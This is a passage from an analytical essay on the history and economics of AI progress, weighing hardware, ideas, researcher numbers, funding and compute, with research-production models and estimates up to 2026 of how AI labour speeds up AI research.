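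The supercomputers of 1998 are evidence that hardware wasn't the only obstacle. They cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec doubted that anybody would devote one to imitating a human when millions of humans were available. But a project like AlexNet would have needed only some of a machine's time. If a $50 million computer lasts five years, a week of its time costs about $190,000. Its thousands of processors would have lost time waiting for data from one another, and the developers would have needed many trial runs, so the real cost might have been a few million dollars, far less than DARPA spent on AI in the 1980s.

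For about 14 years before AlexNet, a rich enough funder could probably have bought the computing power. But the funder would have needed a good reason to believe in large neural networks, and few people believed in them in 1998.

### What else was missing in 1986?

The training pictures didn't exist. ImageNet dates from 2009, and its creators collected the pictures from the web and paid people online to label them. Brooks recalls that in the early 1960s a vision researcher had to print a photograph, wrap it around a drum and scan it with a single light sensor. Cameras that fed images straight into a computer cost tens of thousands of dollars in the late 1970s, and became easier to use only in the 1980s. If each scan took five minutes, scanning 1.2 million prints would have taken 50 people a year. That was possible, but there was little reason to fund it when no computer could use the result.

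Researchers also lacked some important training techniques. Units in 1986 networks typically computed their output with a smooth curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer, so the slopes of eight layers can weaken it by a factor of at least 4⁸, or about 65,000. Large weights can partly compensate, but the early layers tend to learn very slowly. AlexNet instead used units that output zero if their total is negative and the total itself if it is positive. An active unit then has a slope of 1, which doesn't weaken the signal. When the developers tried both kinds of unit in a smaller network, it trained about six times faster with the new kind.

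AlexNet's developers also used dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training so that the network can't rely on memorised details. Brooks mentions another innovation, training a network in stages, but AlexNet worked without it.

These are real ideas, and nobody in 1986 had put them together. But they are simple, and researchers usually find such tricks by training networks and seeing what goes wrong. A researcher who has to wait a month for each result can't try many. Slow computers therefore probably delayed the ideas as well as the results.

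### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) says a research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers didn't widely accept deep networks until decades later.

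The standard processor of the time suited other kinds of program, because it followed instructions one after another and fetched its data through a single narrow channel. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications don't depend on each other, so a machine can do them at the same time. Graphics chips do this because drawing a video game involves the same simple arithmetic for huge numbers of points. According to Hooker, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

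Gamers had paid for the development of these chips. Researchers had argued for highly parallel computers since the early 1980s, and several groups built special machines for neural networks, but demand was too low to cover the cost. Hooker notes that even in recent years, a new chip typically takes two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop.

The programming languages of the time also gave symbolic AI an advantage. LISP and Prolog, the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, were good for writing logical rules but awkward for building neural networks.

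The hardware lottery connects the technical explanation to the social ones. A computer science department in 1985 might have had one job to fill and two candidates, one with an expert system that gave useful advice on a 1-MIPS workstation and the other with a neural network that took a week to learn a few dozen shapes. The department would sensibly hire the first candidate, whose students would write better tools for expert systems, widening the gap by the next year. Over time, symbolic AI would get the staff, grants and textbooks, even if every committee judged the evidence fairly.

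On this account, the field's early agreement on symbolic AI was partly a reasonable response to slow computers. The agreement outlasted this justification, since neural networks were still marginal when the fastest machines could have trained AlexNet. Committees could not have known the machines were capable of this, because nobody had run the experiment.

Hooker admits that it's hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her explanation also can't account for the whole dispute over neural networks, because Minsky and Papert's proofs about single-layer perceptrons didn't depend on how fast computers were.

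Researchers can also influence which hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends developing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. Early advocates of parallel computers tried something similar, and their experience suggests that this approach works only if somebody will pay for the chips.

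Chips may now be restricting research in the same way. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware designed for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. This method starts with a scrambled passage and gradually refines all of it, whereas a typical language model adds one word or part of a word at a time. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design meant to better recognize objects seen from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips most AI researchers use. An idea that runs badly is less likely to get a fair test, though capsule networks may simply be a poor idea.

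### Deutsch's missing idea

In a 2012 essay published by the Oxford Martin School, the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, claimed that AGI research had made "no progress whatever" in six decades because researchers misunderstood what they were trying to build. He did not blame hardware or funding for the lack of progress.

Deutsch was certain that AGI was possible. Under the known laws of physics, a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object to any level of detail, and a brain is a physical object. He thought people differ from other animals and from existing programs in their ability to create new explanations. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argued that people do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by extracting explanations from experience. Nobody can program this guessing because nobody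 knows how it works. He thought a machine that turns rewards and punishments into behaviour was the wrong kind of machine for AGI.

He then argued that the answer might be fairly simple. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the information needed must lie in the relatively small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. Perhaps only a single idea was missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

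This genetic argument is weaker than it looks, because a small genetic change can have a large effect just by making part of the body grow larger. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size makes the difference, the argument supports building bigger neural networks at least as well as it supports looking for a new philosophy. The small genetic difference also works only in combination with everything humans and chimpanzees share. A programmer who discovered Deutsch's idea would still need to reproduce an ape's abilities, including vision and movement, which AI researchers have found very difficult.

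Goertzel replied to Deutsch later in 2012 with his ranking of hardware, funding and integration. He regarded the remaining obstacles as practical and didn't think researchers had to wait for a philosophical breakthrough. On his view, more money would pay for faster computers and the slow work of making components fit together, while on Deutsch's it would mostly pay for more work on the wrong problem.

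Events since 2012 count against the claim that the field was making no progress. AlexNet appeared that year, and developers have since built much more general systems without using Popper's philosophy. Deutsch could answer that none of these systems creates explanations. He has also said, in a talk reported by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. But he would need to say what a system must do to count as creating explanations, because otherwise no achievement could be evidence against his view.

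### Was the goal just very hard?

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell blames overconfidence about AI on four fallacies. People assume that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. They expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for machines, but perception and everyday conversation have been harder to program than chess. They describe programs with words such as "understand" and "learn", which can mislead researchers as well as the public. And they assume that the body plays little part in intelligence.

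In 1976, Drew McDermott, who later warned of an AI winter, suggested that programmers avoid misleading names by calling a routine G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND, then seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. Mitchell found that the names of tests can mislead in the same way. A program can score highly on "reading comprehension" by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, even though it reads much less well than a person.

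The fallacies mainly explain why the forecasts were too early rather than why the work was slow. If Herbert Simon underestimated how hard vision and common sense are because people use them without effort, his deadline was never realistic. Some of the forty-year delay then comes from that deadline, and more money or staff could not have removed that part.

Some of Mitchell's arguments have held up better than others. Mitchell listed conversational companions among the promised technologies that had proved much harder to build than expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. Predicting the next word also looked like a narrow task, yet training on it produced fairly general abilities, so a continuous path from narrow to general intelligence may sometimes exist. But machines still have more trouble with housework than with mathematics, which fits Mitchell's point that tasks easy for people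 can be hard for machines.

Brooks thinks progress has been slow because human-level intelligence is "a very hard goal", not because AI researchers were lazy or stupid. Alan Turing estimated that sixty people working for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, could program a machine to imitate an adult human. Brooks says that AI research had certainly taken a million person-years by 2018. He doesn't show how he got this figure, which would require an average of about 16,000 researchers a year since 1956. The main American AI society had fewer than 9,000 members in 1985, so most of the million must have come later. Even if the true total was only 100,000 person-years, Turing's estimate was far too low.

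Brooks also denies that few people were working on strong AI. He says all AI researchers were ultimately interested in human-level intelligence, even when their results looked narrow. That is hard to reconcile with Nils Nilsson's account of the move towards specialised programs, and researchers can be interested in a goal without working on it.

His best evidence that knowledge can be the bottleneck is the worm *C. elegans*. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but in 2018 nobody could simulate how they produced much of the worm's behaviour. Moravec's conversion rate of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron implies that the worm's nervous system needs about 0.3 MIPS, less than a PDP-10 provided in the 1970s. Even if the true figure is a million times higher, modern computers could easily supply it. So people could not simulate the worm because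 they did not understand what its neurons do. However, engineers may not need to understand a brain to build something as capable.

The explanation "It's very hard" implies only that success will take a long time, so we can't use it to predict when the hard part will be over. Brooks wrote in 2018 that AI was not at "any sudden inflection point". GPT-3 appeared two years later, and the rapid progress since then makes his claim look mistaken.

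### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that AI researchers slowed their own progress by underestimating future computers. They tend to plan as if computing power will stay roughly the same, so they build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This improves results for a few years, until computers become much faster and a general method that can use the extra power overtakes the specialised one. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

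In chess, Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In vision, learned features overtook hand-designed ones, as AlexNet's victory showed.

Ideas still matter in Sutton's lesson. He says that breakthroughs come from search and learning, and someone has to invent forms of them that improve with more computing power. In Go, for example, a player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, so a computer a thousand times faster can examine every sequence only about one move further ahead. Programs became very strong at Go after researchers found a way for them to learn, by playing against themselves, which positions were promising. This idea needed a lot of computing power to work.

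A week later Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied that people had only moved their ingenuity to another part of the job. Designers of image-recognition networks build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and other people choose and label the training data. He also cited a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

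Brooks thought that relying on more computing power was unsustainable. Individual chips were no longer improving as quickly, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. He was right that only very rich companies could afford the largest training runs, but this has not so far stopped progress, as he expected it would. As chips improved more slowly, the companies bought more of them and designed specialised ones.

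Sutton's history has a weakness too, because he chose his examples after seeing which methods had succeeded. A fair test would start with every general method that researchers expected to improve with more computing power and count how many did. General planning programs, for example, also rely on search, but they still could not solve large problems even as computers became faster.

### What scaling shows

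The success of large neural networks supports the hardware explanation more than any argument from the brain does. Researchers in the 1990s had backpropagation and networks of many units, but could use them for little more than reading postcodes and cheques. Networks trained in broadly the same way, with vastly more computing power and data, can hold a conversation, write software and solve unfamiliar puzzles. This is strong evidence that the earlier networks were far too small and that many experts wrongly blamed the method for limits imposed by their computers.

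The improvement in AI models doesn't show that computing power alone was enough, because developers added transformers, better units and new kinds of training at the same time as they enlarged their models. Some economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how much of the improvement came from each. Nobody knows how well a 1986 design would perform on a 2026 computer, because there is little reason to spend millions of dollars finding out.

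There is also good evidence that people learn in some more efficient way. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in twenty years. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and parts of words, over a thousand times as many. Brooks makes the same point about pictures, where a network may need a huge number of examples to learn what a person learns from a handful. He concludes that "something is missing".

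The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, because people also see, touch and move, and they start with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. But Moravec points out that the human genome contains only a few billion bits, so it can't store much detailed knowledge of the world. It probably contains something more like a good learning method, and AI researchers might be able to find a comparable one.

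A missing idea isn't necessarily essential, because computing power and ideas can partly replace each other. AlexNet's developers made training six times faster in one test by changing the network's units, but a funder could otherwise have bought that speed with six times as many chips. Researchers who find a way for models to learn from fewer examples might likewise save a company billions of dollars without giving its models any ability that a larger budget couldn't have bought. An idea would be essential only if some part of general intelligence stayed out of reach without it at any affordable scale. Most respondents to the AAAI survey probably had something like this in mind, and progress since then has weakened their case but hasn't settled the question.

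## How much time would more researchers or money have saved?

A temporary shortage of researchers probably delayed strong AI by much less time than the shortage lasted, because the field later grew large enough to make up the missing work quickly. A permanent shortage would have caused a longer delay, perhaps five years if it halved the field from the beginning. These estimates come from a simple model, which assumes that a lack of researchers limited progress. If the field mainly lacked computing power, extra researchers would have saved less time.

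### A model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation based on the work of Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. In AI, it can stand for how efficiently programs use computing power, so A doubles when a new program needs half as much computing power as an old one to do equally well. L is the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

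The exponent λ is lower when researchers lose more effort by duplicating one another's work. If λ is 1, they lose none, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant staff can keep A growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the growth rate a constant staff can achieve halves each time A doubles.

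When β is above 0, a little calculus gives a more convenient form:

rate of change of A^β = βθ × L^λ

The right-hand side depends on the number of researchers but not on A, so reaching a given level of technology takes a fixed total effort, where each year's effort is L^λ. The total is the same whether researchers put in the effort early or late. A cut therefore delays the goal by the time the field needs to make up the lost effort.

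### What a temporary cut costs

As an illustration, suppose a cut halves the field's staff for six years and everything else stays the same. If λ is 0.5, the remaining researchers supply 0.5^0.5, or 71%, of the original effort each year. The loss is:

6 × (1 − 0.5^0.5) ≈ 1.8 years of effort at the original staffing

If λ is 1, half the staff supply half the effort, and the loss is 3 years.

The final delay is much shorter if the field grows before it reaches its goal. If the field is a hundred times larger by then and λ is 0.5, the researchers supply ten times the original effort each year and make up the missing 1.8 years in about two months. If λ is 1, they supply a hundred times the original effort and make up 3 years in 11 days.

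Growth on that scale is realistic. The main American AI group had 1,241 members in 1973, and a broad count for 2025 includes about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries.

Early help loses its value in the same way. With λ at 0.5, doubling the staff for six years would have added about 2.5 years of effort. A field a hundred times larger could supply that in three months.

### What a lasting shortage costs

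Suppose instead that AI had had twice as many researchers in every year since 1956. If the number of researchers in a field grows at a steady rate, doubling it at every date is like shifting the field's whole history earlier by one doubling time. The field then reaches its goal about one doubling time earlier, whatever the values of λ and β.

The number of people working in AI grew from about 20 at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 to 523,000 in 2025, although the two counts measure different things. That is between 14 and 15 doublings in 69 years, or about one every five years. Twice as many researchers throughout would therefore have saved about five years.

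Ten times as many researchers would have saved about 16 years, but finding that many would have been hard. The leading American AI society would have needed more than 80,000 members by 1985, when universities were already struggling to train enough computer scientists.

### What the model leaves out

The first omission is lost expertise. In the equation, A never falls, whereas in practice some knowledge disappears when a team breaks up.

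The six-year example also assumes that the field returns to its old path once the cut ends. If the cut drives away professors who would have trained the next generation, leaving the field permanently at half its expected size, the delay could be closer to five years than to two months. Early AI was vulnerable to this because a few teachers at a few universities trained many of its researchers.

The equation doesn't include computers, so a researcher who shared a slow machine in 1975 counts as much as one with access to a data centre in 2025. If the computers of 1975 couldn't run the necessary programs, doubling the number of researchers would have saved less time than the model implies, and perhaps none.

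Finally, A rises smoothly in the model, but research sometimes advances in jumps. The chess program Stockfish suddenly became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. If strong AI depends on a few such ideas, the time saved by extra researchers depends on whether one of those researchers would have had the right idea, and we can't predict that from an average.

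### How large are λ and β?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated β for several parts of the US economy. They first calculated research productivity, which is the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Across the whole economy, the number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen by almost half. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At the average rate of decline, the US must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

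They calculated β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so β was 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy it was 3.4. If λ is 1, the staff needed to keep up the pace grows by about 15% with each doubling of chip density, and more than tenfold with each doubling of the economy's productivity.

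Bloom and colleagues assumed λ was 1 rather than estimating it. When they checked their results with 0.75, they still found falling research productivity almost everywhere.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tried to estimate both exponents for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research input by the number of tests its developers ran each day.

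For computer vision and reinforcement learning, they had only a single overall rate of progress and the number of people publishing in each field. They started with very wide ranges of plausible values for λ and β, then narrowed them with the data.

| Field | Research input | λ | β | λ/β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | Researchers | 1 (assumed) | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Chip density | Researchers | 1 (assumed) | 0.2 | 5 |
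| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 1.0 (0.2 to 4.1) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.0 (0.2 to 3.9) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |

The ranges in brackets have a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right. For Stockfish, the standard errors are 0.08 for λ, 0.07 for β and 0.15 for the ratio.

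The Stockfish result implies that doubling the input speeds up progress by about 31%. But the input is computer tests rather than people, and developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, which would make the tests look more productive than they are. The central estimates for the other two AI fields would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles the pace, but their ranges are wide enough to be compatible with severe duplication of effort or none.

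Better statistics can't easily fix this, because researchers and technology have often grown together. If both grow at a steady rate, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, so exponents of 0.5 and 0.5 fit exactly as well as 1 and 1. In the US data that Bloom and colleagues used, the two series are so closely correlated that 66 yearly observations are worth only about three for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues couldn't even rule out from these data a λ of zero, which would mean, implausibly, that extra researchers had made no difference.

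Later work doesn't always add independent evidence. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes its default value for the return to software research from Erdil and colleagues. It also allows for about tenfold uncertainty in how quickly software ideas get harder to find.

### Can extra researchers make up for slow computers?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Economists call researchers and computing power substitutes if more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and complements if each is of little use without the other.

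For an example of complements, let K be the computing power available for research, and suppose that:

research effort = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/K)

If L and K both start at 1, effort is also 1. Doubling both doubles the effort. Doubling only the researchers raises it to 1.33, and ten times as many researchers raise it to 1.82. Effort stays below 2 however many researchers join, because they all have to share the same computers.

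More researchers could plausibly have saved time by designing experiments more carefully, throwing out weak ideas sooner and learning more from small tests. But some ideas work in a small network and fail in a large one, so somebody eventually has to run an expensive experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products.

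Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek chose between computing power and employees from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a company raises its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Computing power and employees are substitutes if this value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

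They first estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power strong substitutes. They then counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. On this measure the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and computing power perfect complements.

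So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions. The data are also rough. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always one-third as large as training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort the second result in particular.

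Company budgets offer another way to estimate the effect of adding researchers. If a company divides its money sensibly, the share it spends on researchers equals the percentage by which 1% more researchers would raise its research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If that share is right for research as a whole and stays constant, doubling only the number of researchers would raise research effort by about 26%. With λ at 0.5, progress would be only 12% faster.

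Economists also assume complementarity in their models without testing it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, assumes that research tasks are complements, so its results can't be used to test whether they are. The paper also notes that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold up progress.

At least in the history of neural networks, researchers and computing power were probably complements, because no number of extra researchers could have trained AlexNet on a mid-1980s workstation.

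### What money could have bought

Money has an advantage over extra people because it can pay for both staff and computers. But doubling a budget usually buys less than twice as much research. Competition for staff drives up wages, as it did during the expert-systems boom, and new hires may be less productive than existing staff.

Spending more on computers mostly lets a laboratory get the same computing power sooner. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, twice the hardware budget puts a laboratory two years ahead. Ten times the budget puts it almost seven years ahead, and a hundred times puts it about 13 years ahead. When prices fall faster, as they did in the 1990s, the same budget increase puts it fewer years ahead.

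Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that computing resources have doubled about every two years over the long run, while the output of AI patents and publications has doubled only every ten years. At the two-year rate, the computing power of 2012 would have cost about 8,000 times as much in 1986, assuming anyone could have built the machine. No plausible increase in AI funding would have covered that. A generous funder could at most have brought the large experiments of the 2010s forward to the late 1990s.

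### Computing power or better algorithms?

Researchers mainly contribute better algorithms, so another way to judge their importance is to estimate how much of AI's progress came from algorithms rather than computing power. The usual method measures how much less computing a developer needs each year to train a model to the same standard. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

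Cunningham and colleagues list several broader estimates, by Anson Ho, Hans Gundlach, Parker Whitfill and their co-authors. Some cover only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and others cover the whole process. The last column compares each estimate with the growth in training compute, which has increased by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. The comparison uses a factor of 4.5 and measures both kinds of growth on a logarithmic scale.

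| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share of progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach, 2025 | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 21% |
| Gundlach, 2025 | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 38% |
| Ho, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 42% |
| Whitfill, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5 times | 45% |
| Ho, 2026 | Whole process | 10 times | 60% |

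Part of the disagreement is about whether to count the large gains developers have made after pretraining, for instance by rewarding models for correct answers. Estimates of pretraining alone leave these out.

The method also counts any improvement that computing power doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that data account for most of the supposed algorithmic progress. The calculation has become less reliable since 2024 because outsiders have little information about how much computing power the newest models used.

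The most important difference for the history of AI is between small and large models. Gundlach and colleagues found that new algorithms helped large models more. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which T is training compute and:

capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until developers get more computing power. In this case, extra researchers in the 1970s could have discovered excellent algorithms and had no use for them. Crediting percentages of progress to algorithms and computing power would also be misleading, because much of the algorithms' share would depend on growth in computing power.

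Cunningham and colleagues point out another possible reason for Gundlach's result. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If they had expected to have only small computers, they might have looked for algorithms that run well on those. This is the best argument that more people could have helped during the decades when AI programs ran on slow machines. But researchers in those decades already had good reason to look for such algorithms, and the ones they found worked mainly on narrow problems.

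### AI systems as extra researchers

AI companies are now adding a great deal of research labour without hiring people, by using their own models for part of the work. This is the best current test of how much extra labour speeds up AI research, though it isn't a controlled experiment because the companies are also buying more computers.

AI companies report rapid growth in their engineers' output and in their own use of AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. When Anthropic compared research decisions by Claude and by its human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share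 of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

All these figures are self-reported, and most measure activity rather than progress. An AI system can write more lines of code than a job needs, and a 100-fold increase is easier to achieve from a tiny starting point. But OpenAI's figure suggests the company values the extra labour, since it could have used those chips for experiments.

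Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. That fits the research model quite well. If researchers were four times as productive and λ were 0.5, progress would be twice as fast. With the λ of 0.39 from Stockfish, it would be only 1.7 times as fast, even without a shortage of computing power. The fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

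A randomised trial can avoid this problem. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. Models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about 2026, but it's a good reason to distrust self-reports.

METR later tested the models' research more directly. In July 2026 it published an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements for less, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars in a run. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain. This is what one would expect to see if extra labour of the same kind soon uses up the easy ideas.

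Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI labour could keep accelerating AI progress without more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Their condition is:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

Models gain 6.5 index points when training compute or algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. The calculation sets the return to research, λ/β in the earlier equation, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Each point on the index must then raise research effort by about 15%.

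Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, well short of 15%. With METR's survey figures, each point added only 2% to 4%.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with 15% is uncertain. The 9% is an average, and the effect seems to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added about 19%. The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It falls to about 7% if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and research inputs still grow threefold.

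Another weakness is that the return to research is calculated by simply dividing the growth of algorithms by the growth of inputs. When Erdil and colleagues did this for Stockfish, they got 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate. If the true return for AI is also a third of the simple one, the threshold rises to about 46%, and AI labour is far below that.

AI companies could get a better answer by randomly giving some teams more labour and others more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones. It would be even cheaper for a company to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.
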